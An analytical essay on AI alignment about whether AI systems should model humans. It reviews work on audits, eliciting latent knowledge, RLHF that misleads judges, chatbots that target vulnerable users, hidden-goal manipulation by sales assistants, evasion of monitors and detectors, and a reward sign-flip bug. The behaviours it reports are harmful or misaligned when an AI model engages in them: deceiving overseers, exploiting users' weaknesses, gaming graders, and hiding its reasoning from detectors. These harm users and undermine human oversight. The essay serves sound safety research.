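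What Lang and Forré call a "human belief model" has four parts. It lists the features that matter to the evaluator, such as whether the hand grasped the ball and whether it scratched the table. An "ontology" specifies how much of each feature every possible behaviour really has. A belief function specifies how much of each feature the evaluator thinks there is, given what they observe. Finally, there can be limits on how the evaluator might value the features, if the designers know of any. The values themselves aren't part of the model, because they are what the designers want to find out:

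true value of a behaviour = sum over features of (actual amount × value of the feature)

evaluator's score = sum over features of (believed amount × value of the feature)

Suppose an evaluator gives 10 points to a video of the hand hovering, because she thinks it has grasped the ball. She gives 6 to another video, because she thinks the hand has grasped the ball but scratched the table. If the designers know her beliefs, they can conclude that a grasp is worth 10 to her and a scratch −4. They can then work out that hovering is worth 0, even though she gave it 10, and subtract 4 points for a scratch she couldn't see.

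This doesn't always work. If no video makes her think the table is scratched, her scores will be the same whether or not she minds scratches, so the designers can't recover that part of her goals. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if no such ambiguity remains, meaning that any change to the values that leaves all her scores the same also leaves the true value of every possible behaviour the same. This holds, for example, if her beliefs across all the videos linearly span every combination of features that can really occur.

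This is a theoretical result with demanding assumptions. The designers must know the evaluator's features and beliefs, and she must be able to assign a number to everything she sees. Lang and Forré admit that nobody has a list of the features people use. They show that a model with different features can replace the true model if it is complete and can represent every combination of goals and scores that the true model allows. They suggest building one from a large AI model such as a language model, but haven't tried it.

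A system that used this kind of belief model would have an explicit model of a mind, but that model could be extremely narrow. It might contain everything the evaluator believes about robot hands but no information for predicting where she would look for her keys.

Despite the name, the equations don't require the evaluator to be human. Lang and Forré mention an experiment with an artificial overseer that could not tell whether an AI had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad. The AI learned to go to the ghost. One could write a belief function for that overseer, just as one could for a person watching a video.

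### Overseers that aren't human

Suppose a language model learns to write programs, and its grader runs each program on 20 test cases, all with numbers below 100. If the model learns that the grader never checks large numbers, it has learned something important, and perhaps exploitable, about its overseer, but not necessarily anything about a human.

The model might instead have learned that programmers tend to test their work with small numbers. This is a pattern in what people make, so it would also help with tests that other people wrote. As long as the grader stays the same, knowledge of programmers' habits is hard to tell apart from knowledge of that one grader. If the developers switch to human-written tests that include large numbers, a model with either kind of knowledge will wrongly expect small ones. It takes many graders, written by different people, to see whether the model is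 using a general pattern.

Graders that are themselves neural networks fall in between. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to long answers. If it learned this from human raters, a system that learns to write long answers has also indirectly learned what raters like. But the higher scores may instead come from a quirk of the reward model that no rater shares. A model of a grader carries information about humans only to the extent that the grader's behaviour depends on human behaviour.

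Garrabrant made a similar point about human overseers in his 2021 conversation with Shah about iterated distillation and amplification. In this proposal by Christiano, people work with AI helpers on questions too hard for them alone, a new AI learns to do what the whole team does, and the process repeats with the new AI as the helper. Garrabrant thought that, if the proposal works as intended, it should work almost as well with "well-intentioned aliens" in place of the humans. In a physics problem, the overseers' job is to break the problem into smaller ones and oversee the work, and there is no obvious reason why they must do this in a human way.

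Someone in the audience objected that aliens wouldn't understand English. Garrabrant agreed that a problem about human society would require information about humans, but he thought the aliens could get it separately, for example by breaking the problem down and asking humans only for facts about social life. He added that he might be wrong about all this, and real human overseers may well pass on more of themselves than a method for splitting up problems.

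If he is right, though, an AI could learn physics under alien overseers without modelling a human. It might still learn which arguments the aliens find convincing, which steps they forget to check and what they believe about its work. A company could truthfully say that this AI had no human model, even if the AI knew how to deceive its overseers.

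## Which human models threaten audits and honest answers

Two well-known arguments against human models are about knowledge that helps a system get past its judge, whether or not the judge is human. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument concerns audits. The other, from Christiano and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation he founded, concerns whether an AI will answer questions honestly. The arguments sound alike but depend on different kinds of model.

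### Auditing a transit system

*Thoughts on Human Models* describes an AI that designs a mass transit system. Its builders aren't sure they have made it safe, so they run it on data about an invented city, then on data about stranger ones, and inspect the results. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and statistics. The builders must then decide whether to let the AI plan the real city.

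Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the designs more if the AI had produced them without modelling humans. The auditors can only check whether a design looks good to them, and some bad designs look good. An AI that models humans will produce designs that suit the auditors as well as the passengers. If it is easier to produce a design that merely looks good than one that is good, the builders should expect the AI to fool them. They compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material. The higher the student's score, the less useful it is for judging how well they know the subject.

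As a made-up example, suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and auditors pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 designs, 45 good ones and 5 bad ones pass, so a design that passes has a 90% chance of being good. Now suppose something has shaped the bad designs to appeal to the auditors, who pass 80% of them. Then 45 good designs and 40 bad ones pass, and the chance falls to about 53%. Passing the audit now barely raises the chance above the original 50%, although the AI makes no more bad designs than before.

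In general:

odds that a passing design is good = odds before the audit × (pass rate of good designs / pass rate of bad designs)

The ratio in brackets is 9 in the first case and 1.125 in the second. If it were exactly 1, the builders could save money by not holding the audit.

### Which knowledge does the damage

Knowing about the auditors doesn't by itself change these numbers. If the AI stores a complete psychological profile of every auditor but never uses the profiles when designing, the auditors will still pass 10% of its bad designs. That rate rises to 80% only if some process favours designs because the auditors like them.

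Selection for designs that fool the auditors can happen inside the AI's training or its search for a design. For example, the AI might generate a million designs and keep the one with the highest predicted approval. Kumar and Garrabrant call this in-loop optimisation. They contrast it with outer-loop optimisation, in which the builders reject a flawed design, debug the AI and try again. The outer loop also favours designs that fool the auditors, even in systems with no human model.

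How bad this is depends on what the builders do after a failure. If they discard the design and start again without using what they learned from the audit, a design that passes still has a 90% chance of being good, however many attempts they need. The chance falls if they repair the failed designs instead. In the first example, 5 good designs and 45 bad ones failed. Suppose the 5 good ones pass after cosmetic changes, while repairs make 15 of the bad ones good and only hide the flaws in another 15, and all 30 of these pass too. Now 65 good designs and 20 bad ones have passed, so a design that passes has about a 76% chance of being good. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this less worrying than in-loop optimisation, because builders repeat it far less often than a training process does.

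What the AI knows about the auditors also matters:

| How the AI uses its knowledge | Designs that are good | Good designs that pass | Bad designs that pass | Chance that a passing design is good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It doesn't use any | 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| It hides flaws where the auditors don't look | 50% | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| It avoids features that the auditors wrongly dislike | 50% | 100% | 10% | 91% |
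| It learns sound engineering from the auditors | 80% | 90% | 10% | 97% |

Passing an audit becomes less informative only when the AI knows which bad designs the auditors will approve. Learning what the auditors are right about can even help. Kumar and Garrabrant's measure, the mutual information between the AI's outputs and human judgement, doesn't separate these cases, so measuring the danger requires looking for what the AI knows about its human judges beyond the facts of the task.

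An AI can exploit the auditors' mistakes without an explicit model of anyone's mind. Suppose it learned to design transit systems from thousands of plans that cities had approved in the past. Cities rarely funded plans with cautious passenger forecasts, so most of the examples have optimistic ones. The AI learns to write optimistic forecasts as just another regularity in the plans, like putting stations near hospitals. But if the auditors also like optimistic forecasts, they will pass more of its bad designs.

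An explicit model becomes more useful to the AI when the audit changes. If the builders hire someone who recalculates every forecast, an AI that relies on the old regularity will get caught. An AI that can represent the new auditor's beliefs might work out that she takes construction costs on trust. It could do this from general knowledge of people, including that they get tired by page 300, without knowing her personally.

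### An experiment with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training could have this effect on real people. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually given through a reward model. In one task, a language model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs.

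For the first task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one made for the task and one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they studied how people check code and found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests in a much larger set. Then 45 people judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

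| Task | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Suppose half of the programs in an audit are correct and people approve 90% of those. An approved program would have about a 75% chance of being correct before the training and 65% after it.

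Only two tests graded the programs during training, yet many of the wrong programs written afterwards passed all of the three to five tests that a human judge had made up, which the model had never seen. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict human-written tests. It might instead have learned only to get easy inputs right, which works because people mostly test easy inputs, and that would again be a regularity. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often, as one would expect if selecting for approval makes outputs misleading.

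They also tried to replace the human judges with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's internal activity. This type of probe had been almost perfect at detecting bad programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the model from this experiment.

Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the training had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passages at all. So in most cases the language model couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, which left little for the language model to learn except how to sound convincing.

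Chandna and colleagues reran the question task with the general reward model, but they restored the passages, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and no longer fell as reward increased. When they went back to the short passages and kept the other changes, the model learned very little, but its accuracy still didn't fall as reward increased. The original result therefore seems fragile.

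Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators can't read everything. That is a fair point about some audits, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the questions should also be missing the text. Chandna and colleagues found that the programming model's training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't retrain the model or repeat the study with human judges. So the people in the original study did approve more wrong outputs, but we can't infer much from this about how often ordinary training has that effect.

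*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On one of its benchmarks, all four kinds of misleading language it measured also became more common, including unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements.

The reruns fit the audit argument fairly well. Kumar and Garrabrant expected human models to be a problem only to the extent that looking good is easier than being good. A model that can't find the right answer can win approval only by looking good, but once it has the whole passage, being right may be the easiest way to win approval.

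### The instrumental policy

The builders could ask the AI whether the transit design is any good instead of auditing it themselves. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano considers an AI that learns both to do a job and to answer questions about the world. Its developers train it on questions that people can answer reliably, and hope that it will also answer harder ones honestly. For instance, if it buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should tell them it expects the merger when they ask what is going to happen.

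Christiano calls it the "intended policy" when an AI answers by translating what it knows into words. But an AI that predicts what a human would say can give the same answers in training. More generally, he calls giving whatever answers score well the "instrumental policy". An AI with this policy gives good answers only as long as good answers score best.

He describes two ways in which training might favour the instrumental policy. First, people make predictable mistakes, and some of these will end up in the training answers. If 50 out of 10,000 answers are wrong, an honest AI loses points on those 50 and an AI that copies people loses none. Second, an AI that has to predict people to do its job already has the machinery for predicting their answers, but might have to build new machinery to put its own knowledge into words. An AI that had never modelled humans wouldn't have any machinery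 for predicting them to reuse, which is why the instrumental policy matters to the debate about human models.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores the problem through an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera would show if a given plan were carried out. The AI searches for plans whose forecast videos look good to people.

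Some of these plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the trick, or it couldn't have forecast the video. So ARC proposes adding a "reporter" that has access to the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Training could produce either of two very different reporters. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

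| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief tapes a photo over the camera, then takes the diamond | A photo with visible tape | "No" | "No" |
| A thief feeds the camera a perfect fake video, then takes the diamond | The diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

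The developers can label a video only if they know what happened, so the training data contains cases like the first three. Both reporters get all of these right, so they have the same training error. If the developers ever mislabel a video because it fooled them, the human simulator does better in training. The human simulator would then encourage the tampering that the reporter was supposed to reveal, since the AI could get a reassuring "yes" for any plan with a good enough fake video.

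One could add harder cases, in which a person secretly operates the vault, tries to fool the others and then labels the video truthfully. This would catch a reporter that simulates a casual observer. However, Christiano and colleagues point out that the reporter might instead simulate someone who checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter would also pass the test, then fail when the AI came up with a trick that relies on physics nobody understands.

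Christiano had written down the difference between the two kinds of answer earlier that year, in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Here q is a question and ω is a video. In the first line, s is a possible course of events as a human would describe it, O(s) is the video that s would produce, and P is how likely the human thinks s is. So HumanAnswer computes what the human would believe after watching the video and answers from that, without using any of the AI's other information. The symbols with a dash are the AI's own versions, and c translates from the AI's picture of the world into the human's. With the perfect fake video, the AI's picture includes the fake, c translates this into "the camera is wrong", and IntendedAnswer is "no".

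To use HumanAnswer, the AI has to learn P and O, which describe how a human thinks the world works and what it looks like on camera. To use IntendedAnswer, it has to learn c. If the AI thinks about the world very differently from us, c may be extremely complicated, and training may find HumanAnswer first. This could happen even if the AI had no other reason to predict people. Christiano wasn't confident about this, and he didn't think human cognition is really this tidy.

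Penalising complexity doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The human simulator only needs a human's model of the world, which stays the same size however big the predictor gets, while the direct translator may have to grow along with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues found a similar problem with penalising slow reporters, but were more hopeful about that approach. They were looking for the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could describe a plausible failure. Their argument shows that nobody can yet guarantee an honest reporter, but not that real systems will learn to be human simulators.

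Research on "verbalisers", language models that describe another model's internal activity in words, offers a present-day parallel. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared verbalisers that had access to this activity with ones that saw only the text the other model had read. On existing tests, the access didn't seem to help. As with the vault, a test can't show whether a system reads another's internal activity if the system could answer the questions without doing so.

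### A model of the overseer's inferences

A simple regularity is enough to spoil an audit, but it wouldn't make a reporter a human simulator. Suppose a reporter has learned to say that the diamond is safe whenever something sparkles on the pedestal. Eventually the diamond will be gone and something else that sparkles, such as a glass of water, will be in its place, and the developers will see that the reporter is wrong. A human simulator is harder to catch because it makes mistakes only where its overseer would. To do this on videos that nobody has labelled, it needs something that takes in evidence and returns the conclusion a person would draw.

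ARC's version contains an explicit model of a mind. It infers what a person would believe about the thief, the camera and the diamond, then answers from those beliefs. A behavioural predictor that went straight from videos to people's answers could do the same harm if it were accurate enough on unfamiliar videos, because it would still have learned how the overseer's conclusions depend on the evidence. Neither system needs to represent what the overseer wants or who they are. The overseer could also be one of Garrabrant's aliens, as long as a fake video would fool it.

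Another difference from the audit argument is that developers may get a human simulator without anyone rewarding the system for deception, even if every label in the training data is correct.

### Hiding information about humans

One might try to prevent this by not letting the AI learn how people reason. Christiano discussed the idea in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (June 2021). He agreed that an AI with no information about humans couldn't reuse a model of them to answer questions, but he expected some information to leak in practice. If the AI sees things people have made, it can learn something about how they think and which concepts come naturally to them. He thought moderate leakage might be fine, but he would be quite uncomfortable with it.

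This objection may be weaker than it looks. An AI can infer how tall people are from the height of a footbridge railing, but it can infer almost nothing about what they would conclude from a video. A lot of information about humans could reach the AI before it knew enough to simulate an overseer.

His point about the training questions is harder to answer. Thousands of labelled videos of the vault would show the AI what people conclude from different kinds of evidence, which is what a human simulator needs. Developers can't hide that information from an AI while teaching it to answer their questions. They could avoid the problem with a protein-design system that never answers questions and gets its scores from laboratory measurements, but then they couldn't ask it whether a protein is dangerous.

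Christiano also worried about "security through obscurity", in which safety depends on an increasingly sophisticated system never learning a fixed set of facts. He preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of humans and of its own training. He sometimes hoped, though, to make the training process too complicated for the AI to predict by having other AI systems take part in it. He compared this to keeping a cryptographic key secret rather than hiding how the encryption works.

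He didn't completely rule out hiding information. Hiding it would undermine his particular arguments for expecting the instrumental policy, and he could imagine returning to the idea if everything else failed. But he wrote that he was "not nearly that desperate yet".

### Mind-blindness and the obfuscated simulator

A less drastic option is to let the AI learn about humans but stop the reporter from using that knowledge. In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and received 197 proposals, some of which suggested training a reporter that would be useless for predicting what people believe. One entrant called this "mind-blindness" and proposed using two extra networks to achieve it. The first learns to predict people's answers. The second, a detector, tries to reconstruct the first network's internal activity from the reporter's. Training then rewards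 the reporter for answering correctly and penalises it when the detector succeeds. The entrant hoped that, although a reporter could easily pretend to be bad at predicting people, it would find it harder to simulate a person without leaving traces in its internal activity.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to all proposals of this type. Cryptographers think it may be possible to scramble a program so that it still works but nobody can adapt it to do anything else. Training could produce a human simulator scrambled in this way, or in some simpler way that still defeats the detector. Suppose an ordinary human simulator has 1 unit of complexity, scrambling it adds 2 more, and a direct translator has 10. The penalty rules out the ordinary simulator, but the scrambled one is still much simpler than the translator, so training may produce it. The detector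 would then find nothing, and the developers would think they had an honest reporter.

A commenter on Christiano's post had already noticed another difficulty with this sort of detector. To find out whether an AI has learned a secret number, developers can train it many times with different numbers and check whether the detector identifies the right one, but they can't repeat the training in worlds where humans are different. A detector that learns about humans may only be reporting information it learned itself, rather than information it found in the AI. A detector with too little time or computing power to learn much might miss information that the AI has disguised.

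The obfuscated simulator is another worst case, and it is unclear whether ordinary training would ever produce one. The risk is probably greater if training rewards the reporter for getting past the detector. The detector is effectively an auditor, so the arithmetic from the transit system example also applies to it. If the developers use it only on finished reporters, and start over whenever one fails, a pass remains informative. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues more generally that some signals of this kind are better held in reserve, while others are better used in training.

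In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) told a language model how suggestible its judge was, which is roughly the opposite of hiding information. The model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the simulated judge was. During training, each prompt stated the judge's suggestibility. Afterwards, the researchers told the model that the judge wasn't suggestible at all, a description it had never seen in training. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained with the same kind of rewards but no descriptions of the judge. A model trained with shuffled descriptions accepted 47.6%, so the extra text alone didn't help.

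This was a tiny experiment, and the method failed in three of the nine training runs. Still, it suggests that information about a judge's errors can make a model more honest if training teaches it to separate those errors from the truth. It is less clear that this would help with the vault. The model may have learned only to say what a stricter judge would accept, which works for addition because a strict judge knows that 3 + 4 isn't 8, but a perfect fake video would fool even the strictest human.

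## Which human models raise the risk of manipulation, inverted values and simulated people

Kumar and Garrabrant had other worries besides audits. Three are that an AI with a small bug might manipulate people, pursue the opposite of human values, or let other actors exploit those values by making threats. Two more are that a detailed human model might contain a being that can suffer or an agent with its own goals. These dangers come from quite different kinds of model, so removing one kind may not reduce the other dangers.

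### Manipulation

The first AGI probably won't match its design exactly, because its builders may be confused or make mistakes in the code. What the AI knows will then affect its behaviour in ways they didn't intend. An AI that can predict people's mistakes and the loopholes they will overlook can much more easily break into secure systems, hide its activity and deceive its operators. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore consider modelling humans "very close" to manipulating them in the space of possible designs. A small error could cause a system to use its knowledge of people against them instead of to help them.

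An AI might manipulate people by planning with an explicit model of a mind. For example, if it wanted an operator to turn off a safety check, it might represent her as tired and inclined to trust the software's vendor, then send her a fake message from the vendor. But an AI might also manipulate people just by learning which words work on whom, as a salesman can with a script he has never thought about.

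In an early example, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get good ratings from users played by another language model. In one setting, the users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as smoking, gambling or theft. Most users rated sensible advice highly, but a "gameable" minority gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the bad habit. The researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as examples for the model to follow and the worst-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid.

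Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbot learned to encourage them while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. One trained model told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that her plan to take medication from work and sell it was clever.

In the main version, the chatbot saw a note about each user, and the notes on gameable users described them as gullible or too dependent on the therapist. This is at least a crude psychological description. The researchers then tried other clues, with half of the users gameable:

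| What distinguished gameable users | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Only their favourite colour, which was red instead of blue | The chatbot learned to target them, faster than when the notes called them gullible |
| Only subtle differences in what they wrote | It struggled to tell them apart after one message but had no trouble after two |
| Nothing until the conversation was under way | It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others |

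You can't tell how someone's mind works from their preference for red. The chatbot needed only a rule like "encourage people who like red", which contains no beliefs or wants. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" slowed the learning because it made the model more careful with those users.

So training can produce manipulation without an explicit model of anyone's mind, as long as something distinguishes the people it works on from everyone else. Williams and colleagues point out that this makes users easier to target than the paid annotators who rate outputs for AI companies. A model usually has no information about which annotator will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

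However, the chatbot in this experiment learned mainly from the ratings. It could try many replies, and training reinforced the ones that succeeded, so it didn't have to predict what would sway anyone. An AI with a single chance to trick a security guard can't learn that way. It would need to predict how the guard would react to something he has never seen before, and an explicit model of his beliefs would be much more useful for that than a list of cues.

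### Later tests of manipulation

More recent models can exploit a person's weakness without any training on that person's ratings. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied 15 language models as customer-service assistants. They found out which of two options each model recommended by default, then gave it instructions, hidden from the customer, to get the customer to choose the other. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. An assistant that had always recommended the refund now cited the customer's money troubles as a reason to take the voucher.

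To separate targeting from ordinary salesmanship, the researchers compared customers who disclosed a weakness with customers who said the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". They measured how much more the hidden goal increased exploitation of the vulnerable customers:

targeting = (rate with goal − rate without goal, vulnerable customers) − (rate with goal − rate without goal, other customers)

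Twelve of the 15 models targeted distress or money trouble. Among the nine open-source models, the average effect was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble. These averages rose to 11.6 and 15.8 when the instructions offered the assistant 100 points for success and told it to reason about what the customer believed, wanted and feared. Reasoning about the customer's mind may help with manipulation, but the offer of points may also explain the increase. Jiang and colleagues didn't test the two separately.

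The models also matched their tactics to each customer's weakness. They usually promised anxious customers relief, described costs to poor customers as savings or investments, and offered lonely customers someone to rely on. This takes some knowledge of humans in general, though most of it could come from sales talk in the training text. The study measured what the models said, not whether real customers would have followed the advice.

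*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether persuasion requires a model of a mind. It distinguishes an associative theory of mind, which links cues to behaviour, from a causal one, which treats beliefs and desires as causes that one can change to alter behaviour. In the paper's game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target lacks four of the nine relevant facts. If it learns two particular facts, it picks the persuader's favourite, but if it learns everything, it picks a different proposal. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and wants, then reveal only the facts that help.

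OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, succeeded 6% of the time when it tried to persuade a perfectly rational program that answered questions but volunteered nothing. That was no better than revealing facts at random. Human persuaders succeeded 29% of the time. When the researchers told the persuaders what information and preferences the program had, o3's success rate rose to 65%, while the human rate was 22%. So o3 could use information about a mind but was bad at getting it. It asked fewer questions than the humans and revealed about twice as many facts.

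When the targets were people instead of the program, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, even when it had to find out for itself what the targets knew and wanted. It succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 34% for the humans, though the gap could be due to chance. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion can work without planning based on someone's mental states, for instance through rhetoric. Alternatively, people may tell a persuader more than the program did. The researchers also allow that o3 may have failed with the program because it has trouble planning several steps ahead. Still, an AI system can be persuasive while failing a fairly direct test of whether it plans with a model of someone's mind.

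The best objection to the manipulation argument is that knowing how to manipulate people doesn't make a system do it. In the customer-service study, GPT-4.1-mini pushed the hidden goal in 67% of replies when its instructions stated the goal plainly. The much newer GPT-6.1-sol, which presumably knows at least as much about people, did so in at most 2.1% of replies under any instructions. GPT-5.4-mini pushed the goal fairly often but exploited customers' money troubles less than the comparison would suggest. So something other than ignorance of humans can prevent this behaviour, at least in models that work as intended. These results are weaker evidence about models that don't work as intended, which were the ones Kumar and Garrabrant worried about.

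### Telling thoughts about people apart

By 2021, Garrabrant thought that the post he had written with Kumar was missing the strongest reason to avoid human models. In his conversation with Shah, he said that modelling humans is close to manipulating them, in that someone watching an AI's thinking would struggle to tell which it was doing. He guessed that 20 years of serious work might let us distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but he saw no hope of distinguishing an AI trying to manipulate a human from one modelling the human for legitimate reasons.

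Suppose researchers look inside the transit-planning AI and find that it represents an auditor as worried about costs. The AI may be about to explain the costs more clearly or to hide them in an appendix. If the researchers find the same representation in an AI that is supposed to be designing a magnet, they can stop that AI without working out what it was going to do.

This argument assumes that people can monitor what an AI is thinking about, that its purposes are much harder to read, and that some useful tasks don't require thinking about people. The resulting ban has to cover models of humans in general as well as the overseer, and harmless behavioural predictors as well as explicit models of minds, because the monitors wouldn't know which thoughts were harmless. The monitors could tolerate a regularity such as the usual height of a railing, provided it didn't set off the alarm.

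Some evidence suggests that the line Garrabrant wants to avoid drawing is hard to draw. When Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out private reasoning before it answered, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, so a reader would have seen a lot of apparent concern for the user. However, the researchers used an extreme prompt to get such detailed reasoning, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answers.

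Jiang and colleagues tried to draw a similar line using only the assistants' replies. A simple detector based on word counts was fairly good at picking exploitative sales pitches out of all replies, but much worse at telling them from other sales pitches. More advanced detectors did better, with 83% accuracy on this harder task when they could also read the customer's message. They missed more exploitation when the customer was vulnerable, perhaps because comforting and exploitative sentences use many of the same words. The line is hard to draw, but "no hope" seems too pessimistic for these cases. An AI that concealed its purposes would presumably be much harder to catch.

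Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as a task gets closer to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about oversight. He thought researchers could look for parts of a neural network that respond to deception, check what a system would have done in other circumstances, or train it on situations designed to bring out bad behaviour. He also put some hope in process-level feedback, which judges how a system reached a result as well as the result. He thought it fairly likely, with many caveats, that training would usually produce the behaviour its designers intended.

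Process-level feedback can teach an AI how people think even when its task is physics, a drawback Shah said he hadn't appreciated before the conversation. He suggested, using a made-up figure, that this might give the AI ten times as much information about humans. For a sales AI, it might add only 1%, because selling already involves so much knowledge of people. So the designers of a physics AI may have to choose between keeping it ignorant of people and letting people supervise its reasoning closely. Shah would still put resources into supervision, which he considered far more likely to work. Garrabrant wasn't confident about which approach was riskier and wanted researchers to explore both because neither satisfied him.

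### Agents in general, and a ceiling on ability

An audience member asked Garrabrant where reasoning about agents in general belonged. An AI could study decision theory, the theory of how an agent should choose, without knowing that humans exist. It might then infer that an agent was running the computer it was on, and attack that agent.

Garrabrant said that thinking about agents in general was already scary, though less scary than thinking about humans. Shah thought that anyone who wanted to exclude the reasoning an AI could use to turn on its operators should probably exclude reasoning about agents too. But Garrabrant feared that an AI might be unable to do anything very powerful without thinking about agents, which he said would doom many plans. Perhaps an AI needs only some parts of agency, such as deciding which problem to use its computing time on, but he was unsure what those parts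 are.

A strict version of the ban would cover even ordinary systems. AlphaZero's search considers how an opponent might reply to each move, so it reasons about something that chooses between options and wants to win. This lets it set a trap on a chessboard but not deceive anyone about anything else, because it has no information about what its opponents believe or the world they live in. Banning reasoning about whoever runs or judges the system, human or not, may make more sense than banning reasoning about every possible agent.

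Yudkowsky suggested a different kind of limit in March 2021, when he commented on a draft by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He wrote that the AGI to aim for, if anyone can build it, would surpass people at engineering but be "infrahuman in human-modeling-and-manipulation". Cotra added a similar idea to her essay. She thought it could be really good to build such a system and use it to reduce the danger from other AI projects, without first learning how to supervise systems that surpass us at everything.

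This limits an AI's ability, whereas Garrabrant's argument is for avoiding all thinking about humans. Under Yudkowsky's limit, an AI could know how tall people are, what a burrito is and even that Tom will look for his keys in the bowl, but it couldn't be as good as a person at working out what people think and getting them to do things.

The ceiling suits the manipulation argument fairly well, but it has to cover both of the abilities that Yudkowsky paired. In the persuasion game, o3 was worse than people at discovering what a rational program knew and wanted, but at least as good at persuading people. A developer who tested only the first ability would have put o3 below the ceiling. The chatbot that targeted people who liked red might also score very low on a test of human psychology, and so fall below the ceiling, while seriously harming the users it had learned to exploit.

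### Values with the sign flipped

Kumar and Garrabrant also considered a bug that makes an AI pursue some goal without limit when its builders meant it to do only a bounded task. They would rather the goal were something abstract, like solving puzzles, than something directly connected to what people want. In their toy example, the bug flips the sign of the goal. An AI meant to solve puzzles would then try to fail at them, but one meant to satisfy human preferences would try to bring about whatever people most want to avoid.

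Seven months later, OpenAI researchers described a real case in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. A reward model trained on people's choices between continuations supplied the scores. A penalty for drifting too far from the original language model kept the text natural. With this penalty, the best possible result of the training is:

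probability of a continuation after training ∝ probability before training × e^(reward / β)

A larger β keeps the model closer to how it wrote before training. Suppose β is 1, obscene text has a reward of −10 and all other text has a reward of 0. If the original model writes something obscene once in every 1,000 continuations, the successfully trained model would do so about once in 22 million. If the reward's sign is flipped, the same formula gives obscene text in about 96% of continuations.

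A change to the code flipped the sign of a language model's reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural language but was trained to get the worst possible ratings. The instructions had told the human raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it expressed a positive attitude, so the model soon wrote only such text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

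The reward model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* predicted the behaviour of a group of raters who were following instructions. It didn't need to represent what they believed or why they disliked anything. But it did encode their preferences, and training pushed the language model to act on that encoding, which is all the flipped-sign argument requires. Yudkowsky's ceiling wouldn't prevent the inversion, because a system can be very bad at psychology and still have an accurate list of what people hate. A system that tracked only people's beliefs, however, would have no preferences to invert.

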